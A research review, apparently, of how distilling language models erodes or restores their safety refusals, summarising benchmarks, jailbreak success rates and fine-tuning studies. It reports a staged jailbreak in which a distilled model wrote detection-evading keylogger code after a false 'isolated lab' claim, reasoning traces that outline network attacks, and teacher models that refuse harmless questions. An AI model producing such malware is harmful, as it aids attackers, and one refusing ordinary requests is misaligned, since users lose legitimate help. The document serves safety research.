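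The student did worse than Llama in five of the six tests. The clearest change was in the code tests, where the harmful rate nearly doubled. The change for cyberattack requests was about 18 out of 377, which could be chance. Llama already helped with most of those requests, so the student had little room to do worse. On the safety-rules test, the student was more than 20 points worse than Llama on security risks but 11 points better on hate and toxicity.

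Zhou and colleagues conclude that distillation reduced safety in all of their tests, but their jailbreak results contradict this. Attacks succeeded on about 60 fewer of the 810 prompts against the student than against Llama, a larger difference than chance would normally produce.

In every row of the table, the student's rate moved from Llama's towards R1's, sometimes past it. On jailbreaks and prompt injection, it ended up within about a point of R1's. If training on maths and code had simply weakened Llama's refusals, jailbreaks should have succeeded more often. They succeeded less often, and jailbreaks were the one test on which R1 was safer than Llama, so the results look more like imitation of R1.

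This could also be an effect of learning to reason. Zhou and colleagues found that R1 and its student usually refuse only when the trace includes a check on whether the request is acceptable, and that this check sometimes exposes a disguised request. Llama either refuses immediately or doesn't refuse. Separating R1's influence from the effect of reasoning would require training the same Llama model on traces from a more cautious teacher, which none of these studies did.

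The refusal rates for harmless requests don't fit the toy example well either. It predicts fewer needless refusals, but on 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, full refusals rose from 2.4% for Llama to 4.4% for the student. That is only five more prompts, and Llama's rate had little room to fall.

#### More capable answers

Some of the rise in harmful answers may be due to better coding skill. For the safety rules, the cyberattack requests and the code tests, an answer counted as safe only if it contained nothing useful to an attacker, so a student that coded better could have a higher rate of harmful answers even if it refused just as often.

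Zhou and colleagues also measured skill separately from willingness. They took questions from the safety-rules test that both Llama and the student had answered unsafely, and had two automated scorers rate how helpful the answers were. The student's answers scored higher. In the phishing test, the student's average score for social engineering was 1.96 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 1.61 for Llama and 2.89 for R1. Llama-3.3 itself graded this test, and all three scores are low, but the student seems to have gained some skill at the task along with its greater willingness to do it.

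#### Harmful material in the traces

Counting only final answers understates how much help a reasoning model gives. In the code tests, 65.0% of the student's traces contained harmful material, compared with 56.8% of its answers. In one example, a user asks R1 how to get into the United Nations' networks. The trace covers several possible approaches, including an attack through a supplier, before mentioning that this is illegal, and the answer is a refusal. Anyone running an open-weight model can read the trace, so this sort of refusal withholds little.

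Jiang and colleagues made each R1 model start with an empty reasoning trace, which made the models safer than any other prompting method they tried. Part of the improvement is automatic, because an empty trace can't contain anything harmful. But a response counts as safe only if its answer is safe too, so the result suggests that the models still had some tendency to refuse and that reasoning often led them away from it.

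#### A direct comparison of answers

Jiang and colleagues also compared responses from the 70B student and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in pairs, using GPT-4o to choose the safer one. GPT-4o chose the Llama-3.3 response in 45.7% of cases and the student's in 32.3%. In the same kind of comparison with the raw Llama-3.1-70B, it chose the student's response 76.6% of the time. So the student had lost some of the safety training it started with but was still much safer than the raw model. The 350 pairs came from responses that Llama-Guard had flagged, so these percentages don't apply to harmful requests in general.

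### The six students in Chinese

In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) set out to measure the safety of all six students before and after distillation. The researchers, who work for the telecoms company China Unicom, used their own benchmark, CHiSafetyBench. It has multiple-choice questions that test whether a model recognizes risky content, and a set of risky questions that a model should refuse, ideally with some constructive guidance.

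The "before" measurements come from the chat version of each Qwen or Llama model, but according to DeepSeek, five of the students started from base versions. The averages therefore show how the students compare with ordinary chat models of the same size. Only the 70B pair, in the last two columns of the table, shows a change caused by distillation.

| Measure | Six chat versions | Six students | Six students after repair | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70B student |
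|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizes risky content | 76.17% | 74.00% | 83.12% | 87.43% | 82.58% |
| Refuses risky questions | 60.65% | 59.36% | 66.92% | 52.48% | 55.08% |
| Refuses and gives responsible guidance | 55.58% | 50.65% | 65.88% | 50.32% | 53.78% |
| Gives harmful answers (lower is better) | 5.58% | 3.13% | 1.55% | 6.91% | 3.46% |

Zhang and colleagues stress that the students scored lower on recognizing and refusing risky content, but the students also gave fewer harmful answers on average. More than half of that net fall comes from the smallest model. The chat version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a maths specialist, answered 15.77% of the risky questions harmfully, compared with 7.13% for the student of the same size. At 14B and 32B, the rate of harmful answers rose from zero in the chat versions to 1.30% and 0.86% in the students.

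In the 70B pair, distillation made the model worse at recognizing risky content but somewhat more likely to refuse, and it halved the rate of harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Llama had seen little Chinese text before distillation and that DeepSeek's data helped it understand the questions. If so, the same distillation made one model safer in Chinese and, on most of Zhou's tests, less safe in English. The tests also cover different subjects, since the Chinese benchmark has little to do with hacking.

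The repaired students had further training on about 50,000 examples, a mix of safety instructions and reasoning problems. On average, they did better than both the original students and the chat versions on all four measures. The R1 models' scores on a coding benchmark fell by 0.3 to 4.1 points. The same group wrote the training data and the safety benchmark, so the gains might be smaller on other tests. Even so, the result suggests that the students' weak refusals came largely from a lack of safety examples in DeepSeek's data, and that developers can add such examples with little loss of skill.

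### A student of Claude

Tests of the R1 students can show what happens to refusals a student already had, but not whether students inherit a cautious teacher's refusals, because R1 wasn't cautious, especially about cyber requests. A student of Anthropic's Claude would be a better test of that. Independent developers have published such models, often starting from a Qwen model, but there is very little evidence about their safety.

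AI Productivity's *Distilled AI Models Can Lose Safety Training While Keeping Capabilities* gives a second-hand account of an informal test of one distilled model by Joe Rork of NetRork LLC. In March 2026, Rork compared crow-9b, a student of Claude Opus 4.6, with Qwen3.5-9B, the model its developers reportedly built it from. He asked both for a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types. He then asked for a version that antivirus software wouldn't detect, and finally claimed that he was working in an isolated lab.

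Qwen refused all three requests. Crow-9b partly complied with the first, adding some warnings, and in response to the third wrote more than 80 lines of working code with several ways of avoiding detection. AI Productivity concludes that crow-9b inherited none of Claude's safety training.

Three prompts can't support that conclusion. Each one built on the last, so they amount to one trial of one student, and another attempt might have gone differently. The version of Qwen the developers started from is also unclear. If it was the raw version, crow-9b never had the refusals that Rork saw in the chat version, and the comparison has the same flaw as the Chinese study. The result would fit the coverage argument if the training data lacked examples of refusals, as the article suggests, but the article doesn't establish what the data contained. It also doesn't describe any test of Claude on the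 same prompts, or of Qwen after similar training on text from another source.

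## Experiments that distil on harmless data

In September 2026, Budathoki and colleagues compared distilled students with copies of the same starting models trained on similar text without a teacher, which none of the tests of published models had done. The starting models were chat models that already refused harmful requests, and they were trained only on harmless instructions, so any change in refusals had to be a side effect.

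### Three chat models trained on Dolly

Each student learned from a larger model in its own family. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct learned from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B-IT from Gemma-2-9B-IT, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The training data were 11,435 examples from Dolly, the dataset of instructions with human-written answers. Training made eight passes through them with LoRA and minimized

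L = (1 − α) L_answers + α L_teacher, with α = 0.5

L_answers is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the human-written answers. L_teacher measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. At each position it is Σₐ q(a) log(q(a) / π(a)), which differs from the logit loss given earlier only by a term the student can't change. Setting α = 0 would leave only ordinary fine-tuning on Dolly. Budathoki and colleagues ran that as a separate condition, and the difference between the two conditions is the teacher's contribution.

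The study measured attack success rates on four benchmarks. AdvBench has 520 harmful prompts and JailbreakBench has 200. SORRY-Bench has 440 prompts in 44 categories. HarmBench's test set has 320 harmful behaviors, and another language model wrote five prompts for each. The table gives the rates on the two benchmarks where safety changed most.

| Student | Benchmark | Starting model | Fine-tuned without a teacher | Distilled |
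|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3B | HarmBench | 12.18% | 22.50% | 39.75% |
| Llama, 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.72% | 28.71% | 30.86% |
| Gemma, 2B | HarmBench | 11.56% | 13.25% | 19.56% |
| Gemma, 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.04% | 53.18% | 51.36% |
| Qwen, 3B | HarmBench | 17.69% | 31.94% | 30.81% |
| Qwen, 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.29% | 41.67% | 40.99% |

Distillation made all three students less safe on all four benchmarks, but by very different amounts. Llama's rate of harmful answers more than tripled on HarmBench and barely changed on SORRY-Bench, while Gemma's tripled on SORRY-Bench and rose by 8 percentage points on HarmBench. On AdvBench, the distilled students gave harmful answers to only 4% to 6% of the prompts, so they kept most of their safety behavior on that benchmark.

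Fine-tuning Qwen on human-written answers damaged its safety as much as distillation did. The same was true of Gemma on SORRY-Bench, where its big loss occurred. Distillation clearly did more damage than fine-tuning on human-written answers only for Llama on HarmBench, where the difference was 17 points.

Gemma's HarmBench rate was also 6 points higher with a teacher, but the figure without one, which comes from training in the model's usual chat format, is doubtful. Fine-tuning in a plain-text format gave a higher rate, 20.37%, and Gemma is the only model in which plain text did more damage than chat format. If the two entries were swapped by mistake, distillation added nothing for Gemma either. The paper has at least one other error nearby, because it gives two different SORRY-Bench rates, 28.71% and 17.80%, for Gemma fine-tuned in plain text.

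Even the Llama result depends on the loss. Budathoki and colleagues repeated the distillation with reverse KL divergence, Σₐ π(a) log(π(a) / q(a)), which mainly penalizes the student for favoring tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability. Llama's HarmBench rate was 26.63% with this loss and 26.38% with a mixture of both divergences, only about 4 points above fine-tuning without a teacher. For Gemma, the same two variants gave SORRY-Bench rates of 41.29% and 38.11%, well below the 53.18% from fine-tuning alone. A teacher can evidently increase or reduce the damage slightly, but most of it comes from training on Dolly.

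#### Errors in the fine-tuning figures

The paper's AdvBench and JailbreakBench results give a different impression. The printed rates of harmful answers for Llama are 2.98% and 7.25% before training, 0.04% and 0.07% after fine-tuning without a teacher, and 4.99% and 8.75% after distillation. If these figures are right, ordinary fine-tuning almost eliminated harmful answers, and distillation looks far worse.

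These figures are almost certainly fractions, which makes the rates 4% and 7%. They can't be percentages, because JailbreakBench has 200 prompts and the paper averages two runs, so the lowest possible rate above zero is 0.25%. Gemma's 0.028 and 0.055 should likewise be 2.8% and 5.5%, compared with 4.0% and 6.5% after distillation. With this correction, distillation is less than 2 points worse than fine-tuning for both models on both benchmarks. For Qwen, whose figures are in the right units, distillation is about a point worse on AdvBench and nearly 2 points better on JailbreakBench.

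### The students and their teachers

The paper reports safety rates for the Llama and Gemma teachers both as released and after fine-tuning on Dolly in chat format.

| Model | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama teacher, as released | 8.69% | 13.26% |
| Llama teacher, fine-tuned on Dolly | 15.69% | 16.37% |
| Llama student | 39.75% | 30.86% |
| Gemma teacher, as released | 14.13% | 12.05% |
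| Gemma teacher, fine-tuned on Dolly | 24.50% | 46.36% |
| Gemma student | 19.56% | 51.36% |

The teachers had probably been fine-tuned on Dolly before distillation, though this isn't entirely clear. The description of the method mentions only the released chat models, but one table labels the teachers "fine-tuned". The instruction-following scores, which use ROUGE-L to measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, also suggest fine-tuning. The Llama teacher in that table scores 30.44, close to the 30.33 of the version fine-tuned on Dolly and well above the released model's 20.20.

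If so, the Gemma teacher had already lost a large part of its refusals, and its student ended up within 5 points of it on SORRY-Bench. But the student's refusals fell just as much when it trained on Dolly without a teacher, so the similarity may not be due to inheritance. The Qwen teacher and student were also close on SORRY-Bench, at 38.75% and 40.99%. The Llama student was much less safe than either version of its teacher. Part of that gap existed before distillation, when the student's SORRY-Bench rate (26.72%) was already twice that of the released teacher.

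### Chat format and plain format

A chat model normally reads a conversation in a fixed format, with special markers showing where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. All the distillation results above come from training in this format. Budathoki and colleagues also trained students on the same examples written as plain text, with simple headings for the instruction and the response. They tested every student in the usual chat format.

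Distilling on plain text damaged safety far less than distilling on chat-formatted text in two of the three models. Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate after distillation was 19.18% with plain text and 51.36% with chat format, and Qwen's HarmBench rate was 17.81% with plain text and 30.81% with chat format. Llama's HarmBench rate still rose to 29.81% with plain text. Format had a similar effect on fine-tuning without a teacher. According to the paper, a model learns to refuse in conversations that contain chat-format markers, so training it to comply in the same format weakens the link between the markers and refusing.

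#### Whose format matters

In logit distillation, the teacher and the student can receive the same prompt in different formats. Budathoki and colleagues used this to test which model's format causes the damage, and concluded that the student's is the main cause. Their figures only weakly support that conclusion.

| Student's format | Teacher's format | Llama, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
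| Before distillation | | 12.18% | 16.04% |
| Plain | Plain | 29.81% | 19.18% |
| Plain | Chat | 11.44% | 16.90% |
| Chat | Plain | 13.44% | 18.33% |
| Chat | Chat | 39.75% | 51.36% |

Using chat format for only the student raised the rates by 1 to 2 points over the starting model, while using it for only the teacher changed them by less than a point. The student's format seems to matter slightly more, but both effects are tiny beside the 28 and 35 points from using chat format for both. For Llama, using plain text for both was also much worse than either mixed pairing, so matching the two formats may matter more than the chat format itself.

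The result for the Gemma student in chat format with a plain-format teacher is especially hard to explain if the student's format causes the loss of safety behavior. Half of this student's training loss came from the same human-written answers, in the same chat format, that raised the rate to 53.18% without a teacher. With the plain-format teacher added, the rate was only 18.33%. Perhaps the teacher's probabilities conflicted with the human answers and the student learned little from either. The instruction-following scores of the mixed pairs would show whether this happened, but the paper doesn't report them. It also has no mixed pairs for Qwen.

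Training the student in chat format isn't sufficient for a large loss in Gemma, but it may still be necessary, since plain-text training never produced a large loss in the chat-format tests.

#### Whether plain text protects refusals

Budathoki and colleagues suggest training students in plain text and deploying them in chat format when safety is the main concern, but students trained this way improve less at the task. Distillation in chat format raised Gemma's average ROUGE-L score from 22.35 to 30.18, while plain text raised it only to 23.63. Qwen gained 6.5 points in chat format and 1.5 in plain text. Llama's gain in plain text was a little over half its gain in chat format. A student that has hardly changed will keep its refusals, so some of the apparent protection may just be the result of weaker training.

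Mixing the formats recovers instruction-following but not safety. With half the examples in each format, Gemma scored 29.60 on instruction-following, almost as high as with chat format alone, but its SORRY-Bench rate was 38.94%.

The protection also depends on users keeping to the chat format. When Budathoki and colleagues tested the students in plain text, those trained on plain text were much less safe than their starting models.

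| SORRY-Bench, tested in plain text | Starting model | Distilled in plain text | Distilled in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 35.15% | 50.61% | 54.39% |
| Gemma | 19.92% | 40.99% | 71.51% |
| Qwen | 44.92% | 57.65% | 54.09% |

Gemma's rate after plain-text training rose by 21 points on this test, compared with 3 points when the test used chat format. Results on HarmBench varied more across models. The rate rose by 17 points for Gemma and 4.5 for Qwen, and fell slightly for Llama. The usual chat-format test therefore seems to miss much of the damage from plain-text training. The refusal direction, which barely moved in these students, was also measured only in chat format. A company that runs the model on its own servers can enforce chat format, but anyone who downloads an open-weight student can prompt it in any format.

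### A medical model copied from its answers

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, trained a student only on its teacher's written answers, without the probabilities that Budathoki used. They acted as someone trying to copy a medical model, Meditron-7B, through its public interface. They sent it 48,000 questions from public medical datasets and trained a Llama-3 8B model on 25,000 of the answers, using LoRA and three passes through the data. The training took 16 hours on one GPU, and they estimated the cost at about $12.

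All three models then answered 50 handwritten prompts covering ten kinds of medical misuse, including self-harm, forged prescriptions and biological weapons. Llama Guard judged the answers. A second test used 5,000 prompts that another language model produced by rewording harmful requests.

| Measure | Teacher | Starting model | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not refuse (50 prompts) | 14% | 78% | 94% |
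| Gave an unsafe answer (50 prompts) | 66% | 46% | 86% |
| Gave an unsafe answer (5,000 prompts) | 48.88% | 47.66% | 65.28% |

The student was less safe than both the starting model and the teacher on every measure. It refused 3 of the 50 prompts, compared with 11 for the starting model and 43 for the teacher. Jahan and Sun conclude that the student inherited the teacher's medical skill but not its safety.

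The teacher refused 43 of the 50 prompts but gave 33 unsafe answers, so at least 26 answers must count as both refusals and unsafe. Some of the "refusals" were really warnings. When asked how to fake a heart attack, for example, the teacher replied that this was possible but unethical. A loose definition of refusal may explain part of the overlap, and mistakes by Llama Guard may explain the rest. How cautious the teacher looks depends on which figure is used, so the size of the safety gap between teacher and student is uncertain.

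The comparison with the starting model is more useful, but lost refusals can't explain the whole increase in unsafe answers. The starting model, Llama-3 8B, was apparently a raw pretrained model and refused only 11 of the 50 prompts. If refusals count as safe answers, losing all of them could add at most 11 unsafe answers, but the student gave 20 more than the starting model. So at least 9 of the extra unsafe answers must come from prompts that the starting model had answered harmlessly without refusing, perhaps because it rambled or missed the point.

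The larger test also suggests that the student got better at answering. Llama Guard sorts unsafe answers by type, and one type is specialist advice, such as doses and step-by-step procedures. The starting model gave 930 answers of this type and the student gave 1,685, which accounts for most of the increase in unsafe answers. (The totals printed in that table, 2,556 for the teacher, 1,736 for the student and 2,617 for the starting model, are the numbers of safe answers, so the percentages beside them are unreliable.)

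Evidence that the student gained the teacher's medical knowledge is thin. Jahan and Sun measured how similar the models' answers were on harmless questions but didn't report how many the student got right. On BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, the student's answers were less like the teacher's than the starting model's had been (0.42 against 0.50). On another measure, they were slightly more like the teacher's (0.35 against 0.32).

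A small amount of training was enough to do harm. Students trained on 5,000 answers responded unsafely to 76% of the 50 prompts, and those trained on 10,000 responded unsafely to 86%. A student trained on only 1,000 answers, all to questions from one dataset of medical research papers, reached 68%. This roughly fits the early damage that the toy example predicts, although most of the effect here may come from students getting better at answering. Jahan and Sun didn't train the same model on medical answers from doctors or another AI system, so their experiment can't show whether Meditron's text had any special effect.

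### Learning from probabilities or from text

The two experiments differ in too many ways to show whether a student loses more safety from a teacher's probabilities or from its text. *To Distill or Not to Distill*, an anonymous submission to the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, directly compared response distillation with methods that use the teacher's probabilities or the raw scores behind them (logits). All of the methods made students less safe, and logit distillation did 50% more damage than response distillation. These results come from a summary in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, written while the submission was under review.

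The summary doesn't give the models, the benchmarks or the underlying rates, and "50%" could mean a relative increase or 50 percentage points. It mentions two proposed causes. After logit distillation, students were less certain of their next token on safety tests, and the meaning of their answers drifted unexpectedly.

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* might suggest the opposite, since its students learned planted refusals more easily from probabilities than from text. But its training prompts contained the trigger for those refusals. On ordinary harmless prompts, a good teacher gives refusal almost no probability, so its full probabilities may push the student harder towards complying.

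Using probabilities didn't consistently make students less safe in Budathoki's experiments. Adding them raised Llama's HarmBench rate by 77% relative to fine-tuning with one version of the loss and by less than 20% with the other two. It made almost no difference to Qwen, and with some losses it made Gemma safer. The condition without a teacher used human answers, though, so it didn't test response distillation. A clean comparison would train two copies of the same student on the same prompts, one on the teacher's written answers and the other on its probabilities.

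### Model size, adapters and judges

The best-supported finding is that training on harmless data can make a student less safe than its starting model. This happened in four starting models from three families, with human-written and model-written answers, and with several loss functions. The amount of safety lost is much harder to predict because it depends on the model, the benchmark and the prompt format. These experiments provide no good evidence that the teacher is usually the cause.

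All of the students had 8 billion parameters or fewer. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma teacher lost about as many refusals on Dolly as its 2-billion-parameter student did, so larger models can lose them too. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* reports rises of 0.85 to 8.43 points for three students with 12 to 14 billion parameters, though these were trained differently, on a teacher's answers to harmful prompts. None of these models is as large as a leading open-weight model, which can have hundreds of billions of parameters.

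Both experiments also used LoRA. Full fine-tuning destroyed refusals much faster in tests by Guo and colleagues, so these results could understate the damage. In the multilingual experiments, however, the rate for Gemma-2-2B rose from 5.0% to 21.6% with LoRA and to 19.8% with full fine-tuning. The full fine-tuning run used a tenth of the learning rate, which probably limited the damage. A developer with a large budget would often train all the weights, but Budathoki and colleagues leave the comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning to future work.

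Automated judges scored every answer. On 300 answers in the multilingual experiments, GPT-4o labelled 150 as unsafe and human raters labelled 136. These totals are reasonably close, but even equal totals can hide disagreements about individual answers. The HarmBench rates are less reliable because they come from a HarmBench classifier, and one such classifier missed many harmful answers in the experiment by Wan and colleagues. In neither distillation experiment did people check whether the judge was equally accurate on a model's answers before and after training.

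Neither experiment trained a student on code or reported separate results for cyber requests. Budathoki and colleagues point out that code has its own formatting, which could interact with the chat markers in ways that ordinary instructions don't. So for the student trained on code repairs, the direction of the change is fairly predictable, but its size is unknown.

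## Experiments that teach refusals on purpose

If the coverage argument is right, a student will learn to refuse harmful requests when its training data pair such requests with the teacher's refusals. Several groups have tried this to make small models safer, with mixed results. In one experiment, two of the three students gave harmful answers more often after training on a safer model's refusals.

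### Refusals copied from o1-mini

That experiment comes from *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. The researchers sent OpenAI's o1-mini 28,190 prompts in ten languages, on subjects such as illegal activity, hate speech and malware. They then used LoRA to train three small chat models on o1-mini's final answers, with two passes through the data.

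They tested the students on MultiJail, a set of 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages, only four of which were also in the training data. GPT-4o labelled each answer as safe, unsafe or invalid (garbled or irrelevant). The attack success rate was 3.1% for the teacher, o1-mini, and higher for all three starting models, so copying the teacher well would have made them safer.

The table also includes results from a second version of the experiment, in which the students trained only on the teacher's plain refusals. The maths scores come from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

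| Model | Measure | Starting model | Trained on all answers | Trained on plain refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Attack success rate | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Maths score | 60.6% | 53.0% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Attack success rate | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Maths score | 92.1% | 87.5% | 87.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | Attack success rate | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | Maths score | 70.4% | 62.6% | 61.5% |

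The researchers repeated the training on all answers with different random seeds. Gemma's rate averaged 19.7% and Qwen's 8.6%, so both increases are real. Llama's increase is not statistically significant, and three of its four runs ended slightly below the starting rate. But Llama also gave fewer safe answers in those three runs, because more of its answers were invalid.

Some of the increase in Qwen's unsafe answers may come from better language skills. It originally gave invalid answers to 87% of the Swahili prompts. Training made its Swahili more coherent, although the training data contained no Swahili, and its unsafe answers increased as its invalid ones decreased.

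#### Three proposed causes

The researchers blame borderline answers, small flaws in the teacher, and forgetting. They tested only the first.

A borderline answer is technically safe but discusses a dangerous subject at length. When asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, the teacher, o1-mini, mentioned his infrastructure projects and then explained why they couldn't be separated from his crimes. After training, Gemma answered the same question by listing his ideas, including anti-Semitism. It had learned from o1-mini to discuss the subject, but not to do so with the same judgment. A language model judge classed 33.1% of o1-mini's answers as borderline, 57.2% as plain refusals and 9.7% as neither.

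Training only on plain refusals made Qwen and Llama safer than they were at the start and roughly halved Gemma's final rate. This is good evidence that the form of the refusals matters, but it doesn't show that borderline answers caused all of the harm. The plain-refusal version also used 43% less data and left out the "neither" group, where the judge was told to put any harmful answers.

The idea that students magnify a teacher's flaws is conjecture. The researchers point to o1-mini's own 3.1% attack success rate, but they didn't trace any student's harmful answer to a flawed example.

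Their evidence for forgetting is the loss of 5 to 8 points in maths. But the students trained on plain refusals lost about as much, and two of them became safer. Forgetting may well explain the maths scores, but it isn't a good explanation for the lost refusals in Qwen or Llama.

The study also doesn't test how the students respond to harmless requests that sound dangerous. A model can lower its attack success rate by refusing too much, and training on 16,115 plain refusals could easily have that effect. The maths scores show only that the students still answered ordinary questions.

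### Learning from a written policy

Another approach, called deliberative alignment, gives the teacher a safety policy and trains the student on the teacher's reasoning about it. OpenAI has used this approach for its own reasoning models. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) applied it to five of the six students that DeepSeek distilled from R1.

The researchers collected about 41,000 harmful requests and wrote a policy for each of eight categories of harm. They gave R1 each request with the relevant policy and recorded its reasoning trace and answer. GPT-4o scored every example for safety, use of the right rules, and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 examples received the top score on all three, and from these the researchers chose a varied set of 1,000. The examples don't include the policy itself, so a student has to learn it from R1's reasoning.

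The table shows three of the students' average share of unsafe answers on four safety benchmarks and their average score on five tests of maths, code and knowledge. The chat versions are the models that Qwen's and Llama's own developers trained to refuse.

| Model | Unsafe: chat version | Unsafe: R1 student | Unsafe: after STAR-1 | Reasoning: R1 student | Reasoning: after STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
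| Qwen, 1.5B | 18.4% | 64.2% | 9.7% | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| Qwen, 7B | 19.3% | 54.6% | 6.7% | 60.4% | 57.4% |
| Llama, 8B | 15.0% | 44.3% | 5.4% | 56.3% | 55.2% |

Across all five students, the unsafe share fell by an average of 40 percentage points. The loss of skill was small, although the 7B model's score on a coding benchmark fell from 73.8% to 68.3%. Jiang and colleagues had earlier built a safety dataset of 40,000 examples for such models, but Wang and colleagues report that it improved safety much less. They credit their own result to the reasoning about policy and the strict filter.

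The students were also safer than their teacher normally is. Jiang and colleagues had measured unsafe rates for R1 of 15.3% on plain requests and 37.2% on jailbreaks. On the same two benchmarks, again with Llama Guard as the judge, the three students in the table had rates of 0% to 6.7% on plain requests and 7.2% to 15.2% on jailbreaks. The students could be safer because R1 was given the policy when it wrote the examples, and GPT-4o removed the bad ones. So a student's refusals depend on which of the teacher's answers go into the training data, and these can be much safer than the teacher's usual answers.

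### The gap between teacher and student

The R1 students already wrote out their reasoning before they answered. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tried the method on six ordinary chat models that answered without doing so, with up to 14 billion parameters. Their seven teachers were DeepSeek's six R1 students and QwQ. They used the same 41,000 requests and removed unsafe answers with Llama Guard 3.

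The table gives attack success rates on 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak for the five students with a published starting rate.

| Student | Starting model | Taught by one of the six R1 students | Taught by QwQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | 51.1% | 18.8% to 26.5% | 67.3% |
| Qwen, 0.5B | 48.1% | 11.6% to 16.4% | 37.6% |
| Qwen, 14B | 35.4% | 9.8% to 22.2% | 54.2% |
| Qwen, 7B | 24.8% | 20.0% to 35.5% | 35.5% |
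| Llama, 1B | 18.7% | 11.0% to 47.3% | 20.4% |

The three models that were least safe at the start improved with every R1 teacher. The two safest models gained little and often got worse. Llama became less safe with six of the seven teachers.

A safer teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training requests, yet the Llama student was safest with the 8B teacher (11.0%) and least safe with the 70B one (47.3%). QwQ was the worst teacher for most of the students, although in tests by Jiang and colleagues it had been by far the safest model on plain requests. The training runs with QwQ as teacher may have failed more generally, since its 1.5B student scored only 5.7% in maths, compared with 20% to 46% under the other teachers.

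Pathmanathan and Huang call this an alignment gap between teacher and student. They didn't run the teachers on the same benchmarks as the students, so the size of the gap is unknown. Llama Guard 3 also scored the final tests, so the students may have learned to score well with that particular judge.

The choice of teacher also affected maths skill. The 14B student scored 44.2% with the 1.5B teacher and 87.1% with the 32B teacher. The weaker teacher produced the safer student, with an attack success rate of 9.9% on StrongReject against 17.2%. A developer who chose a teacher by attack success rate alone could therefore end up with a much less useful model.

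The students did resist a more persistent attack better than the original models. In one test, another language model kept rewording a harmful request for up to eight turns. The attack succeeded on 68% of requests against the original 7B Qwen model but only 18% against its student. For the 1B Llama model, the rate fell from 88% to 68%.

The training data included requests for help with hacking. Under the policy for criminal requests, the model should refuse these but may give historical accounts of how famous hackers worked. Requests about crime made up 30% of the training prompts, but the published results aren't broken down by subject.

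#### Tracing unsafe answers to the starting model

Many of the students' harmful answers occurred by chance, on requests they had learned to refuse but did not refuse reliably. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful request. Of the requests that had first produced a harmful answer, a good share got safe answers in more than half of the samples.

The researchers then compared each student with its own starting model. The student's token probabilities were closer to the starting model's when the student answered harmfully than when it answered safely, and its activations showed the same pattern more clearly. The researchers conclude that the harmful answers are remnants of the starting model that training on the teacher's reasoning had not replaced.

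They used this to build a correction in which the student writes eight answers and the system keeps the one whose activations at the final token are least similar to the starting model's. On average, this cut attack success rates on three benchmarks by 28% to 35% of their previous level. It also lowered maths scores by 8% and general knowledge scores by 11%. Choosing the best layer of the network for each benchmark after seeing the results gave larger safety gains of 42% to 56%, so those figures are an upper limit. The correction sometimes backfired, as with the 7B Qwen student taught by the 8B teacher, whose StrongReject rate rose from 22.6% to 31.9%.

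This evidence for the starting model's role is suggestive but indirect. The training added refusals that follow a discussion of policy, so these answers would look least like the starting model's no matter what caused the harmful ones. The correction may just be a way to pick out refusals. It also isn't part of the student's weights, so someone who downloads the student can leave it out.

### A teacher that refuses almost everything

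*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) made four chat models safer by distilling each from an altered copy of itself. It built on the finding by Arditi and colleagues that strengthening one direction in a model's activations makes the model refuse.

1. They found the refusal direction by comparing activations on 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions, then added it at one layer while the model ran. The resulting teacher refused almost everything. One version wouldn't say who Larry Page is, and another warned that cleaning a showerhead was unsafe.
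2. They had the teacher refuse the harmless instructions and looked for the tokens that the added direction had made much more likely. For each of the first five to seven tokens of a refusal, they calculated log(q(a) / π₀(a)), where q is the teacher's probability for token a and π₀ is the starting model's. The 200 tokens with the highest values each got a vote, and the 50 tokens with the most votes overall formed a set S. It included words such as "Sorry", "illegal" and "harmful".
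3. The student started as an unaltered copy of the model and wrote eight answers to each of 100 harmful prompts. At each position, training reduced

loss = Σ π(a) log(π(a) / q(a)), summed over the 50 tokens in S

where π is the student's probability. This is on-policy distillation with the reverse KL divergence, except that the loss ignores the rest of the vocabulary.

The table shows the average attack success rate on seven safety benchmarks, the average score on five tests of general skill, and the share of 805 harmless instructions each model refused. Each cell gives the figure before and after training.

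| Model | Attack success rate | General skill | Refuses harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9% → 0.9% | 71.7 → 71.4 | 2.2% → 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6% → 1.5% | 68.9 → 69.2 | 1.4% → 2.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3% → 4.1% | 63.6 → 62.9 | 2.1% → 2.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% → 3.5% | 63.6 → 63.2 | 1.6% → 1.2% |

Both Qwen models became about three times as safe, while the Llama models improved only slightly. Skill barely changed when the models always chose the most likely token, but with more random sampling, Llama-3.2-3B's average skill score fell from 60.1 to 55.6.

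#### Why over-refusal did not carry over

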